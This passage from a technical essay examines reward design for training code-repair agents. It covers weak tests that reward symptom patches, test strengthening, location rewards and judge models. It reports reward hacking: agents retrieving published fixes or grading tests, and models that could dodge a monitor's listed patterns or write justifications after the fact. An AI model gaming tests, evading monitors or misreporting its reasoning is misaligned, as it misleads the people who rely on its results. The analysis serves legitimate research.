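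If the published gains come mainly from leaked requirements, agents given only the requirement should do about as well as agents given both the requirement and the diagnosis. If the diagnosis itself helps, agents given both should do better, most clearly on the unreported failures and in the reviewers' judgements.

Another group should get a plausible but wrong diagnosis of the same bug, for example that the scheduler should have accepted None. Smytzek and colleagues tested only diagnoses of unrelated bugs, which an agent can easily ignore. The bugs should be too recent for the models to have seen their fixes. Each condition also needs several runs, because mini-SWE-agent with Qwen3.5, given the same cause chains, produced different results on up to 73 of the 300 issues from one run to the next.

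An easier first step is already possible because Smytzek and colleagues published all their diagnoses and repair runs. Someone could run the patches that RepairAgent wrote with and without the cause chain against new tests for the same defects. RepairAgent had access to the original tests in both conditions, so if the patches written with the cause chain still did better on the new tests, leaked requirements would be a much less likely explanation.

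## Whether stronger tests are enough as a training reward

Stricter tests can catch patches that leave a defect in place. If a lab also uses them to score a model's attempts during training, they affect which patches the model learns to write. Whether they are enough to teach it to fix root causes depends on how training uses the scores to update the model and on how many good patches the tests wrongly reject.

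### What a crash-only reward teaches

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method introduced earlier, converts the reward R of each attempt at a bug into an advantage:

advantage = (R − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and an advantage further from zero causes a larger change.

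Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the scheduler bug. Three repair the loader, three add a guard like "or 0", and two still crash. If the tests check only for the crash, six attempts get a reward of 1 and two get 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is sqrt(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.43. If the tests also check the deadline and the retry pause, only the three repairs to the loader get 1, so the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48.

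| Attempt | Number | Advantage, crash-only tests | Advantage, strict tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-cause fix | 3 | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| Symptom patch | 3 | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| Failure | 2 | −1.73 | −0.77 |

With crash-only tests, half of the encouragement goes to symptom patches. The share is larger if the model already tends to write guards. With one root-cause fix and five symptom patches, each of the six would still get +0.58, but the symptom patches together would get five sixths of the total.

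Once a model can stop nearly every crash, it often learns nothing from a test that checks only for the crash, because every attempt in a group passes. Codex stopped 97.2% of the original crashes in PatchBench. If each attempt in a group of eight had that chance independently, all eight would pass about 80% of the time. If four of those eight were root-cause fixes and four were guards, strict tests would still separate them, with advantages of +1 for the fixes and −1 for the guards.

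Strict tests also have a weakness. If none of the eight attempts repairs the loader, they all get a reward of 0, and the model doesn't even learn that stopping the crash is better than leaving it.

### How many rewards would go to invalid patches

PatchBench gives a rough idea of the scale. Averaged over the 11 agents that Shen and colleagues tested, 83.1% of attempts stopped the original crash and 45.3% passed every check. If a lab rewarded every patch that stopped the crash, (83.1 − 45.3) / 83.1, or about 45%, of its rewards would go to invalid patches. The same calculation works for stricter rewards:

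| What earns the reward | Attempts rewarded | Rewards that go to invalid patches |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the original crash | 83.1% | 45% |
| Stopping every related crash tested | 65.9% | 31% |
| Passing every check except the comparison of outputs | 53.4% | 15% |

The estimate assumes that a model in training would write patches like those of the 11 agents, and the 45% figure varies from 36% to 56% among them. It also assumes bugs like those in PatchBench, which were deliberately selected, so the share is probably lower for security bugs in general. The patches counted as "invalid" include some that removed the flaw but broke something else. On the other hand, about 7% of the patches accepted from two agents still left part of the cause in place, and if that held for all 11, the 45% would rise to 49%.

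The table also counts rewards rather than what the model learns from them. A wrong patch has no effect on training if every attempt in its group passes.

Ordinary bugs come with more tests, but many rewards are still doubtful. Zhang and colleagues found that a quarter of passing SWE-Gym patches were wrong, and they could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct. Between 19% and 36% were wrong at every level of difficulty, so a lab can't avoid the problem by choosing easier or harder tasks. In the Arctic-SWE project, Liu and colleagues checked 17,861 tasks from three training collections. On 5,351 of them (30%), a plausible but wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward.

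### How current systems compute the reward

SWE-Master uses the 0-or-1 reward described earlier, but its version of GRPO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts in the group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example above, crash-only tests would still give both kinds of patch the same score, +0.29, and failures −0.86, while strict tests would give root-cause fixes +0.71 and everything else −0.43.

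Most of the adjustments that Song and colleagues made address problems other than distinguishing a repair from a guard that passes the tests. Early in training, about 20% of attempts reached a limit on time, turns or text length before submitting a patch, often because the agent kept writing and revising its own tests. These attempts scored 0, which lowered the average reward, although 24.3% of them had already solved the task. The researchers therefore submit whatever patch exists at the limit, for half the usual reward. They also block the commands "git log" and "git show", which could reveal the maintainers' fix.

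*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains one model in two roles, without human bug reports. As the injector, the model explores a working project, finds out how to run the tests, breaks the code, and weakens the tests so they no longer detect the damage. As the solver, it sees the broken project and the tests the injector removed, and has to make those tests pass. The solver's reward is +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. The scoring program restores the original test files before running them, so the solver gains nothing by editing them.

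The injector's reward depends on s, the share of solver attempts that succeed. A valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s if some attempts succeed and others fail, so a bug repaired in one attempt out of eight earns 0.78, and one repaired in half of them earns 0.10. The reward is −0.8 if all attempts or none succeed, and −1 if the bug is invalid. In practice, this feedback made little difference compared with simply rewarding valid bugs.

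When a solver fails, the code with its failed patch becomes a new and often harder bug for another attempt. The method stops after one such round. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way gained 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and did better throughout training than the same model trained on human-written issues and tests.

Self-play has an advantage for root causes because the injector breaks working code, so the original code is a correct version to compare against and the exact location of the damage is known. This system uses that advantage only in part. One validity check restores each damaged file on its own and requires at least one failing test to pass again, which shows that every damaged file contributes to the bug. But the solver's reward still depends only on the tests. A symptom patch such as a guard earns +1 if it passes them, and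 the system never returns to it because only patches that fail become new bugs.

The most effective bug-injection methods delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. A guard can seldom replace a deleted function, so symptom patches may work less often on these tasks, though Wei and colleagues didn't measure this. When they simply asked the model to inject a bug, it tended to change single values, such as 0 to 1, and the solver learned less.

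Testing a whole project thousands of times takes a lot of computation, so some systems instead reward a patch for resembling the reference patch. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* gives the earlier SWE-RL as an example. On the scheduler bug, this reward would correctly score Patch B above Patch A. But it would also give a high score to a patch that returns 60 * int(text), which looks almost the same as Patch B but turns 30 seconds into 30 minutes. It would also give a low score to a correct fix written differently from the reference.

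Training can also reward partial success, for example by scoring a patch on the share of tests it passes. Xu and colleagues point out that this can undervalue a difficult test, which may cover a function that matters as much as those covered by a hundred trivial tests. If the settings project had 50 tests that already passed, plus one for the crash and one for the deadline, an agent that did nothing would score 50/52, Patch A 51/52 and Patch B 52/52. Xu and colleagues' method, CodeLift, groups tests that the same patches fail and gives more weight to groups that few patches pass. The deadline test would then count for much more, but only if someone had written one.

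### Four ways to make the tests stricter

For crashes, a lab can generate variants of the failing input. PatchBench's two fuzzing runs take 20 minutes per bug, and the lab can reuse the inputs for every later attempt. The lab should rarely reject a good patch, because each variant crashes the old program but not the repaired one, and no good patch should crash on it either. The method needs both a correct patch, to sort the inputs, and a failure that a machine can recognise, such as a crash, which a wrong deadline doesn't cause.

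For ordinary bugs, someone has to work out the correct output for each new input. Zhang and colleagues turned scripts that had exposed wrong patches into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. They kept a test only if it accepted the reference patch and every other patch they hadn't labelled wrong. This protects good patches, but the tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches in a later sample. Liu and colleagues strengthened 4,909 of their 5,351 loose test suites and required every new check to follow from the issue or established public behaviour.

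Comparing the program's output with that of a correctly patched version catches more wrong patches. In PatchBench, dropping this check would have raised the average success rate by 8.1 points, and the Codex patches that only this check caught were all wrong. The check takes some engineering. The researchers had to record each program's final output and run the reference version three times to discard inputs whose results varied. Comparing intermediate values would be riskier, because two correct programs can compute the same answer in different ways. Even comparing final outputs penalises a good patch if the requirements allow several answers and the reference gives a different one.

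Training can reuse the tests that maintainers wrote with their own fix, but these tests reject many correct patches. Zhang and colleagues judged the tests for 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks and found that 1,091 tasks (55%) had a test that rejects a reasonable fix. In about half of these, the test required behaviour that the issue didn't specify. One pandas issue specified a deprecation warning but not its wording, and the test required the maintainers' exact sentence. Every attempt in one training group added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the sentence passed.

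A false rejection does the same kind of harm in training as a false acceptance. Suppose the strict tests in the scheduler example wrongly rejected one of the three repairs to the loader, perhaps because of the wording of an error message. The other two would get +1.73, and the rejected repair would get −0.58, the same as the symptom patches. In a task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, 30 of 40 training attempts met the issue's requirements but earned no reward. The only attempt that earned one had added something that wasn't in the issue.

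The fix is often to correct the task description rather than the test. Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the descriptions of 184 tasks. In one task, adding a single sentence raised the base model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

Hiding the tests prevents the agent from writing a patch to fit them, but only if it can't find them elsewhere. Liu and colleagues ran 60 trials on SWE-bench Pro with the project's history and the internet available. In 19 of them, the agent used the published fix or the grading tests, which raised its success rate from 50% to 65%. When they blocked both routes, they found no such cases. Isolating the agent also makes some tasks unusable, because their reference patches can't pass without a network connection. After removing these tasks and a few with unrelated defects, the researchers had 483 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified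 tasks left. Hiding the tests also makes an unstated requirement more harmful, since the agent can't discover it.

### Teaching a model to write the tests

A lab that wants stricter tests for thousands of tasks will probably have to generate them. Generated tests do expose wrong patches. *Probe to Generate* reports that its added tests lowered the scores of ten leading agents on SWE-bench Verified by 4.2% to 9.0%. But generated tests can also reject correct solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes a programming problem where new tests cut false positives from 20.28% to 3.00% but also cut acceptance of correct solutions from 100% to 80.52%. On another problem, the new inputs were so demanding that most correct solutions timed out.

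*ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests. The reward rises with the average of the share of correct patches that the tests accept and the share of incorrect patches that they reject. If the 20.28% and 3.00% in the example above are shares of wrong solutions accepted, the new tests would have lowered this average from 0.90 to 0.89. A lab might still prefer the new tests if it cares more about rejecting symptom patches than about accepting correct ones.

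The reward requires training patches already labeled correct or incorrect. If the labels come from weak tests, a patch that fixes only the symptom may be labeled correct, and the test writer will then lose reward for catching it.

Even thorough automatic checks miss many faulty patches. *SoK* (2026), a review of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, examined security patches that had passed all automatic validation. Manual review found faults in 20 of 53 patches from one system and 26 of 57 from another. Some of the faulty patches addressed the wrong root cause. For infinite loops, a common mistake was to cap the number of iterations instead of repairing the loop.

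### Watching what the agent does

*The Verification Horizon*, by the Qwen Team, argues that no fixed reward will keep working as models improve, because a model in training learns to exploit whatever its reward misses. People can't fully state in advance what they want from a program, and they often notice an omission only when they see a bad result. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as intended. It concludes that labs have to keep rebuilding their checks as the model gets stronger.

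Before training, the team filtered the tasks with a judge that explores each one and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. On tasks that people had labelled, the judge's best version approved 87% of those whose tests matched the instructions, and 76% of the tasks it approved had matching tests. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual but left results on SWE-bench Verified about the same.

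In one set of practice runs, 60% of all attempts passed. The agent retrieved the published solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, so the reward favoured looking up the answer. The team therefore added a monitor during training that reads the full record of each attempt, including commands, network access and edited files, and reduces the reward when the record matches a list of suspicious patterns. Another agent periodically reviews a sample of recent attempts and adds new patterns to the list.

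The table gives averages over three SWE-bench variants:

| Share of attempts | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests without a suspicious pattern | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Pass the tests with a suspicious pattern | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests overall, 61% compared with 69% when the two rows are added. A lab that looked only at test results would have preferred the model that cheated more. The improvement is probably real but may be overstated, because the same monitor was used to train the model and to classify its attempts as clean. A model could learn to avoid the listed patterns but still cheat in ways nobody has listed yet.

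This kind of monitoring does little to prevent symptom patches. An agent that reads the error message, adds "or 0" to the scheduler, runs the tests and submits does nothing suspicious. The monitor makes it more likely that the agent wrote the patch itself, but tests are still needed to determine whether the patch is right.

### Two experiments with stronger tests

No published experiment from 2026 appears to have trained a model on stronger tests and then counted its symptom patches. Two studies come close, and their results differ.

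Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. Each task's original tests were known to accept a wrong patch. The run with strengthened tests scored higher on SWE-bench Verified at every point of comparison. It scored 59.1% after 200 training steps, while the other run never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

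The model trained on strengthened tests also appeared to learn more slowly. By step 250 it had solved 29.0% of its training tasks on all eight attempts, compared with 40.9% for the other run. Liu and colleagues use the difference to estimate how much of the apparent mastery came from wrong patches. Some of the difference may instead come from good patches that the new tests reject, because the researchers guaranteed only that the reference patch still passes. But false rejections alone would hardly explain why the model did better on new tasks.

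Zhang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO, three times on 512 audited tasks and three times on the same tasks with their 493 new tests added. On the 143 tasks that received new tests, the average reward was about 13 points lower throughout training in the runs that used them. Stricter tests reject more patches from any model, so they also applied the new tests to patches from the runs that had never trained on them. The reward fell by about as much. In the two runs where they could make this comparison, training on the new tests made the model pass them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often.

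This is the most direct evidence so far on whether stricter tests change what a model writes, and the effect was close to zero. But the new tests covered just over a quarter of the tasks and caught a quarter of the wrong patches, so most wrong patches still received the full reward. They also checked only for regressions, not for incomplete fixes like Patch A. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests for every task, which may explain their larger effect, but most of their comparisons are based on a single run.

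In the same study, removing or repairing tasks whose tests reject good fixes had a clearer benefit. It raised scores by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with training on an equally large and difficult set of original tasks. The damage comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves, which made up about a fifth of the groups of attempts it learned from. Many labs discard tasks that the model never solves, but this left all of those harmful tasks in place. Although 74% of the never-solved tasks did have a faulty test, such tasks hardly affect training because every attempt gets the same score.

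Neither study can show whether the models wrote fewer symptom patches on new bugs, because both measured success with the benchmarks' original tests, which accept many wrong patches. A model that learned to repair the loader could get the same score as one that learned to add "or 0". To check for a difference, researchers could give both models new bugs and grade the patches as in the experiment proposed for diagnoses, with tests for unreported failures and a blind review. This would take fairly few resources compared with the training itself.

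## Whether rewarding location and diagnosis trains better repair

Under strict tests, a failed attempt earns no reward, even if the agent correctly traced a stray None value back to settings.py. A lab can reward that progress by scoring the places an agent identifies as faulty, or by having a judge model score how the agent investigated. Such rewards have raised benchmark scores a little, but the labs using them measured only how many patches passed, so it is unclear whether the models also write fewer patches that fix only the symptom.

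### Scoring the files an agent names

The usual location reward compares the files an agent names with the files that the reference patch changes. Precision P is the share of named files that are correct, and recall R is the share of correct files that the agent named. The F score combines them:

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

F1 sets β to 1 and weights precision and recall equally, while F2 sets it to 2 and gives recall more weight. In the settings project, where the reference patch changes only settings.py, an agent's answer would score as follows:

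| Files the agent names | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| settings.py | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| settings.py and scheduler.py | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| settings.py and nine others | 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| scheduler.py | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This reward distinguishes an agent that suspects the loader from one that considers only the scheduler, whereas a test that checks just for the crash does not. It also gives credit to an agent that traces the bug to the loader but writes a broken patch.

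In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained models with fewer than two billion parameters only to find files, so that a larger model could start the repair from a short list. Their agent reads an issue and has up to ten turns to search the project, mainly with a tool that takes a plain-language description and returns matching code. It then submits a list of files, optionally with line ranges or function names. The reward is the list's F1 score, minus 0.5 if the agent never searched or didn't submit properly.

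On SWE-bench Lite, this reward raised the file F1 of a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 55.1 to 67.3 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model whose searches the small model had first learned to imitate, scored 64.0. But recall rose by only one point, from 71.7 to 72.7. The small model mostly learned to leave wrong files off its list, and it found few defects it had previously missed.

The file reward raised F1 for finding the right function only slightly, from 8.0 to 9.5. A reward that summed the scores for files, classes and functions raised it to 13.8. An agent with only ordinary keyword search did much better on functions (25.1) after training with the file reward, although it did slightly worse on files (63.8). Some agents may have found the right function without listing it, since the file reward gave no credit for naming functions. Still, a good file score is weak evidence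 that an agent knows which code in the file is wrong.

Lasbordes and colleagues measured only how well and how quickly their agents found files, not whether their file lists helped another model repair more bugs. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, even correct locations added only a few points, which suggests that the main benefit would be speed.

### From file to function to line

A finer reward can lead a system from the file to the faulty line. Garg, Yang-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)*, built a localizer from three small networks, which rank the files, the functions in the chosen file, and the lines in the chosen function. Each network earns a reward that depends on how high it ranks the correct item. The total is

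R = λ_file · r_file + λ_func · r_func + λ_line · r_line,

where the λs set how much each level counts. The reward has gates: r_func is zero unless the chosen file is correct, and r_line is zero unless both the file and the function are correct. If the file network ranks scheduler.py first and settings.py second, it gets the smaller reward for second place, and the other two networks get nothing.

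The alternative is to give a reward of 1 if all three choices are correct and 0 otherwise, which leaves the networks with little to learn from while they still make many mistakes. Garg and colleagues report that the rewards for intermediate steps contributed substantially to their results. In their final training method, however, they trained each network separately and always gave it the correct file or function to start from, so training never exposed it to the effects of an earlier mistake.

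The system ranked lines poorly. Garg and colleagues scored its rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which gives each bug a score of 1 if the correct item is first, 1/2 if second, and so on, then averages the scores. On issues from SWE-bench Verified, the system scored 0.42 for files, 0.28 for functions and 0.10 for lines. These results are inflated because the researchers added the correct file to the candidates whenever the initial search missed it.

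The labels also mark the defect only roughly. The fix touched several lines in 242 of the 393 SWE-bench issues used, but the system learns to pick one correct line at a time.

### When a correct fix is somewhere else

Rewarding location can penalise valid repairs, because a correct fix in another file would score 0, the same as adding "or 0" to the scheduler.

One way to limit the damage is to reward location only when the patch fails. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes this approach, which the Chinese video company Kuaishou used to train a coding model. A patch that passes every test gets the full task score wherever it makes the change. A failed patch can still earn partial credit from an F2 score for the files the agent found and from the share of tests that passed. This avoids penalizing unusual but correct repairs, but it also gives the full score to a guard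 that passes weak tests, so the location reward can't distinguish Patch A from Patch B once both pass.

Another option is to train on bugs whose location is known for certain. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert about 140,000 bugs into 77 working projects and kept 60,000 of them. They then built example repairs step by step. At each step, a teacher model proposed several actions, and a scoring program that was given the bug's location chose one. The program gave higher scores to actions that improved the test results, moved closer to the relevant functions, revealed useful information or resembled the known repair, and lower scores to long or repetitive actions.

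A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these examples solved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 33.6% for the same model trained on ordinary successful repairs. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 59.2% and 56.4%. The scoring program combined six criteria, so the comparison doesn't show how much location contributed to the gains.

Kimi-Dev, an open model with 72 billion parameters, locates the files to change and then edits them. Its developers used reinforcement learning only for the editing stage, because earlier training had already made the model good at locating files. Editing also suits test-based rewards better, because a lab can run an edited program but can score a choice of files only against an answer key.

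### What the judges look for

A judge model can read an agent's whole trajectory and score the investigation, instead of checking where the agent looked. Three systems from 2026 do this, and they differ in how much weight they give to finding the cause.

Orchard, the Microsoft framework, has the most detailed published scoring rule. Its judge gives each of seven qualities a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the process reward is their weighted average:

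| Quality | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fix quality | A small change that fixes the root cause, in files the agent has read | 0.15 |
| Relevance of the agent's tests | They show the bug before the fix and check it again afterwards | 0.18 |
| Coverage | They include edge cases | 0.12 |
| Rigour | They check exact values instead of just printing "passed" | 0.15 |
| Discrimination | A wrong or partial patch would fail them | 0.14 |
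| Regression checks | The agent ran the relevant existing tests | 0.12 |
| Integrity | The tests really ran, and the agent acted on failures | 0.14 |

Only the first row covers the root cause, and its score also depends on the size of the change. Suppose one agent adds "or 0" to the scheduler and tests the crash thoroughly, earning 0.2 for fix quality and 0.9 for everything else. Its process reward is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.80. Another agent repairs the loader but checks its work less carefully, earning 1.0 for fix quality and 0.6 for everything else. Its process reward is 0.66, so the agent that patched the symptom would get the higher reward.

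The judge might detect the problem, because its input includes the reference patch and the names of the hidden tests when it assesses relevance, coverage and discrimination. A test that covers only the scheduler should lose points, but only if the judge infers that the hidden tests or the reference patch require more.

KAT-Coder-V2.5's judge instead looks for specific faults in three areas: diagnosis and reproduction, checks after the fix, and general working habits. The team wrote the list by reading real trajectories and noting recurring mistakes. One fault is editing the code without first reproducing the bug, running a test or debugging. Others are failing to test the scenario in the bug report, skipping relevant existing tests, and repeatedly running tests from the wrong directory. A separate criterion, the closest to judging the diagnosis itself, covers agents that don't reproduce the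 failure but accurately identify the root cause by reading the code.

Han and colleagues have a model write a different list of criteria for each issue. The criteria specify which files or functions should matter, what kind of change to expect, whether the agent should follow an orderly path from finding the fault to checking the fix, and how many steps are reasonable. The final score is a weighted sum of how well the trajectory meets each criterion.

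For the scheduler bug, such a list could include inspecting load_timeout and making it handle numbers without a unit. This would directly reward finding the cause, but it would also bring back the problem with location labels. If the list named only load_timeout, an agent that correctly fixed the bug in a function that prepares the text for the loader would get a lower score.

### Combining the judge's score with the tests

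If a judge's score were simply added to the test result, an agent with a good explanation and a broken patch could outscore one with a working patch. Han and colleagues rule this out with a gate. For a judge's score s between 0 and 1,

reward = (1 − γ)s if the patch fails, and γ + (1 − γ)s if it passes,

where γ is between 1/2 and 1. With γ = 0.7, failed patches earn between 0 and 0.3 and passing patches between 0.7 and 1. The judge can rank attempts within each group, but no failed patch can outscore a passing one.

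In the earlier example of eight attempts, crash-only tests gave three root-cause fixes and three guards the same advantage of +0.58. If the judge scores the fixes 0.9, the guards 0.4 and the two failures 0.2, then with γ = 0.7 the advantages become +0.77 for the fixes, +0.36 for the guards and −1.70 for the failures. Training still encourages the guards, but only about half as strongly as the fixes.

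The judge matters most when every attempt passes. With four root-cause fixes and four guards, it can produce the same advantages of +1 and −1 as strict tests. The size of the difference in the judge's scores hardly matters, because the calculation divides by the spread of rewards within the group. Scores of 0.9 for the fixes and 0.8 for the guards would produce the same advantages. But the division would also amplify a small, unjustified preference for tidy explanations. It amplifies small differences in the same way when every attempt fails, which is the case that supporters of process rewards most want to improve.

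The gate also limits the reward for a good diagnosis. An agent that traces the failure to the loader but makes a typo in its fix will always score below one that silences the crash and passes the tests. A lab could relax the gate to reward the better investigation, but its model could then score higher for a convincing report than for a working program.

KAT-Coder-V2.5 gives the test result the most weight and uses the judge and a set of automatic rules for smaller adjustments. The KwaiKAT Team doesn't publish the reward weights, so it isn't clear whether an attempt that fails the tests but scores well with the judge could outscore a flawed attempt that passes. Peng and colleagues also don't give a formula for combining Orchard's process score with its test reward.

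### How accurate the judges are

Of the three judges, KAT-Coder-V2.5's has the strongest connection to human judgement. The team found that an ordinary model didn't follow the list of faults reliably, so it trained a specialised judge on trajectories that people had labelled. If H is the set of faults the people found and J is the set the judge reported, the judge's own reward is

r = |H ∩ J| / |H| − λ|J \ H|,

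where |J \ H| is the number of false accusations and λ is the penalty for each. When the people found no faults, the first term is 1. Suppose λ is 0.2 and the people found two faults. A judge that reports one of them and one false fault earns 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If it reports both and eight false ones, it earns 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so it can't do well by objecting to everything.

The team kept only labels that the trajectory fully supported and discarded ambiguous cases. This gives the judge cleaner examples, but it probably leaves out many of the borderline cases where a judge is most needed, such as a guard that could be either a workaround or the missing input check. The team doesn't report how often the trained judge agrees with people on new trajectories.

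Han and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of trajectories. In some pairs, one trajectory passed the tests and the other failed. In the rest, they used the language model MiniMax 2.5 to pick the trajectory with the better process. They also used MiniMax 2.5 to write the original lists of criteria, and they report no comparison with human reviewers. The judge may therefore have learned one model's standard for good debugging, including its mistakes.

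Peng and colleagues show that their judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training, with gains in fix quality and in the agent's tests. The same judge supplied the reward, so its scores would rise whether the model investigated better or learned what the judge scores highly. They don't report whether human reviewers agreed with the scores.

### What the judges added to repair

Two of the three systems have results on SWE-bench Verified with and without the judge. The third column gives the score after training with test rewards alone.

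| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Tests only | Tests and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-TRACE, 4 billion parameters | 37.8% | 36.2% | 38.9% |
| SWE-TRACE, 30 billion parameters | 59.2% | 61.1% | 63.5% |
| Orchard, 35 billion parameters | 61.4% | 69.1% | 69.7% |

The SWE-TRACE comparison is the cleaner test because both versions of each model started from the same point and differed only in the reward. Adding the judge to the reward raised the small model's score by 2.7 points and the larger model's by 2.4 compared with training on tests alone, or 12 to 14 more solved tasks out of 500. More than half of the small model's difference arose because training on tests alone made it worse than its starting point. The version trained with the judge gained only 1.1 points over that starting point.

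Orchard's difference of 0.6 points is only three tasks, which is too small to attribute to the judge even though each figure is an average of three runs. The run without the judge was also a strong baseline. It kept generating attempts at each task, up to a limit, until it could form a group with a reasonable balance of passes and failures. Peng and colleagues had also chosen training tasks that an earlier version of the model solved at least once in eight attempts. This removed many of the tasks that the model had little chance of solving, where a process reward can help most.

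KAT-Coder-V2.5 has no comparison of this kind. It scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, behind Claude Opus 4.8 at 69.2%, but its developers changed many things at once. For example, they cut the share of training attempts with a fault in the test environment from about 16% to below 2%. That fix could improve a model considerably without any help from a judge.

Peng and colleagues also trained their model to imitate the useful parts of failed attempts. To find these parts, they told a model that an attempt had failed and asked it to estimate, at each step, how likely the agent had been to succeed. They kept only the stretches where the estimate rose, which typically covered exploring the project, finding the right file and partly working out the cause. Training on 32,000 successful attempts gave a score of 59.3%, and adding stretches from about 32,000 failed ones raised it to 61.2%.

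The result suggests that a partial diagnosis is worth keeping, although the second model also had more material to learn from. The estimates need more checking. They rose and then fell in 98.9% of cases, which Peng and colleagues take as a sign that they follow the agent's real progress. But the prompt required the estimate to drop at the agent's critical mistake and not to keep rising, so the pattern mainly shows that the model followed instructions.

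Han and colleagues found a larger benefit when they used their judge during the repair itself. At each step, the 30-billion-parameter model proposed several actions and the judge picked one. This raised the model's score from 63.5% to 71.2%. Choosing among several complete attempts reached 69.9% and needed about three times as many program runs. The judge therefore seems to recognise steps that lead to passing patches, which is useful whether or not those patches fix the cause. However, the formula for generating the criteria includes the test suite as an input. If those tests are the ones used for grading, part of the gain could come from leaked requirements.

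None of these studies counted root-cause fixes. Orchard's score for fix quality comes closest, but it is one model's judgment and is also part of the reward. The results show that judges can help models pass somewhat more tests, but not whether the passing patches, including those that would have passed without a judge, fix the root cause more often.

### Whether good habits cause good repairs

Process rewards are based on the assumption that an agent that investigates properly will write better patches. *Beyond Resolution Rates*, the April 2026 study of agents' trajectories, supports this, since agents that gathered context before editing succeeded more often.

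The evidence is correlational, however. Strong models may read more before they edit and also write better patches, without the reading improving the patches. The type of bug may also affect both. For example, a clear issue may name the files worth reading and also be easier to resolve. If so, training a weaker model to open more files would make its trajectories look more like a strong model's without improving its patches.

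Other results suggest that what an agent reads matters more than how much it reads. The models Han and colleagues trained with a judge solved more issues than those trained on tests alone and used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. In the libsndfile case described earlier, Codex found the cause and kept reading related functions but then wrote a symptom patch, and a reward for opening files before editing would have given it full credit.

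### When a judge rewards ritual

A model trained against a judge may learn routines that earn points without improving its repairs. It could write a reproduction script for every bug, run the whole test suite and report that all checks passed, whether or not it understood the failure. *The Verification Horizon* warns that judge models are easier to exploit than tests.

Orchard's scoring rule guards against some of this. A test command that collects no tests scores 0 for relevance, and a script that prints "works" without checking anything scores 0 for rigour. The judge also has to cite commands and outputs from the trajectory. These rules make it harder for a model to get credit for tests that check nothing, but it could still write thorough tests for the wrong part of the program.

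A lab could replace some of the judge's estimates with measurements. Orchard's judge estimates whether a wrong patch would fail the agent's tests, but the lab could run those tests on the old code, the reference patch and the many failed patches it already has from other attempts. A useful test should fail on the old code, pass with the reference patch and fail with most of the wrong ones. The main risk is that a good test might fail with the reference patch because of a detail that the issue left open.

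Some rewards could discourage diagnosis. Han and colleagues include a reasonable number of steps among their criteria, and their example repairs favour the shortest successful path. When the tests check only for the crash, the shortest path is to add "or 0" to the line in the error message. Their scoring program partly offsets this by giving higher scores to edits that resemble the known repair. A lab without a known repair would be safer applying a length penalty only to attempts it has good reason to believe are correct.

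### When the agent doesn't use its diagnosis

An agent can also explain a bug accurately without using that explanation to write its patch. It might add the guard first and explain the loader bug afterward, or explain the loader bug correctly and still patch the scheduler.

Some training data may teach a model to justify a patch instead of finding one. The KwaiKAT Team took tasks that its model had never solved and gave it hints about what to inspect, without revealing the solution. About 20% of the new attempts passed, which suggests that better-directed investigation leads to more repairs. The finished examples couldn't include the hints, so the team kept each successful patch and had a model write a new trajectory that led to it. The team checked that each new trajectory contained no trace of the hints and agreed with the patch and the test results, but the model still wrote the reasoning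 after the patch had been found.

A gate like the one in SWE-TRACE prevents the agent from earning a high reward with an explanation alone, since the patch still has to pass. It doesn't help when the patch only adds a guard, the tests are too weak to catch this, and the agent explains the fault in the loader well. A judge could compare the explanation with the patch and deduct points when the patch leaves the diagnosed fault in place. This is easier than judging the diagnosis from scratch. If the agent blames load_timeout but its patch doesn't affect what load_timeout returns, the agent should have to explain why.

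To test whether an agent relies on its written diagnosis, researchers could stop an attempt after the diagnosis, replace a statement such as "the loader returns None for numbers without a unit" with a plausible but false one, and let the agent continue. If it writes the same patch without going back to check the code, the written diagnosis probably had little influence. Testing every training attempt this way would take too many runs, but a lab could test a sample to find out whether its reward is producing explanations that the agent doesn't use.

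### Testing a diagnosis by running the program

A more direct check is to score the testable predictions described earlier. After the agent diagnoses the loader bug, the lab can run the old program on settings such as "45" and "45s" and count how many outcomes the agent predicted correctly.

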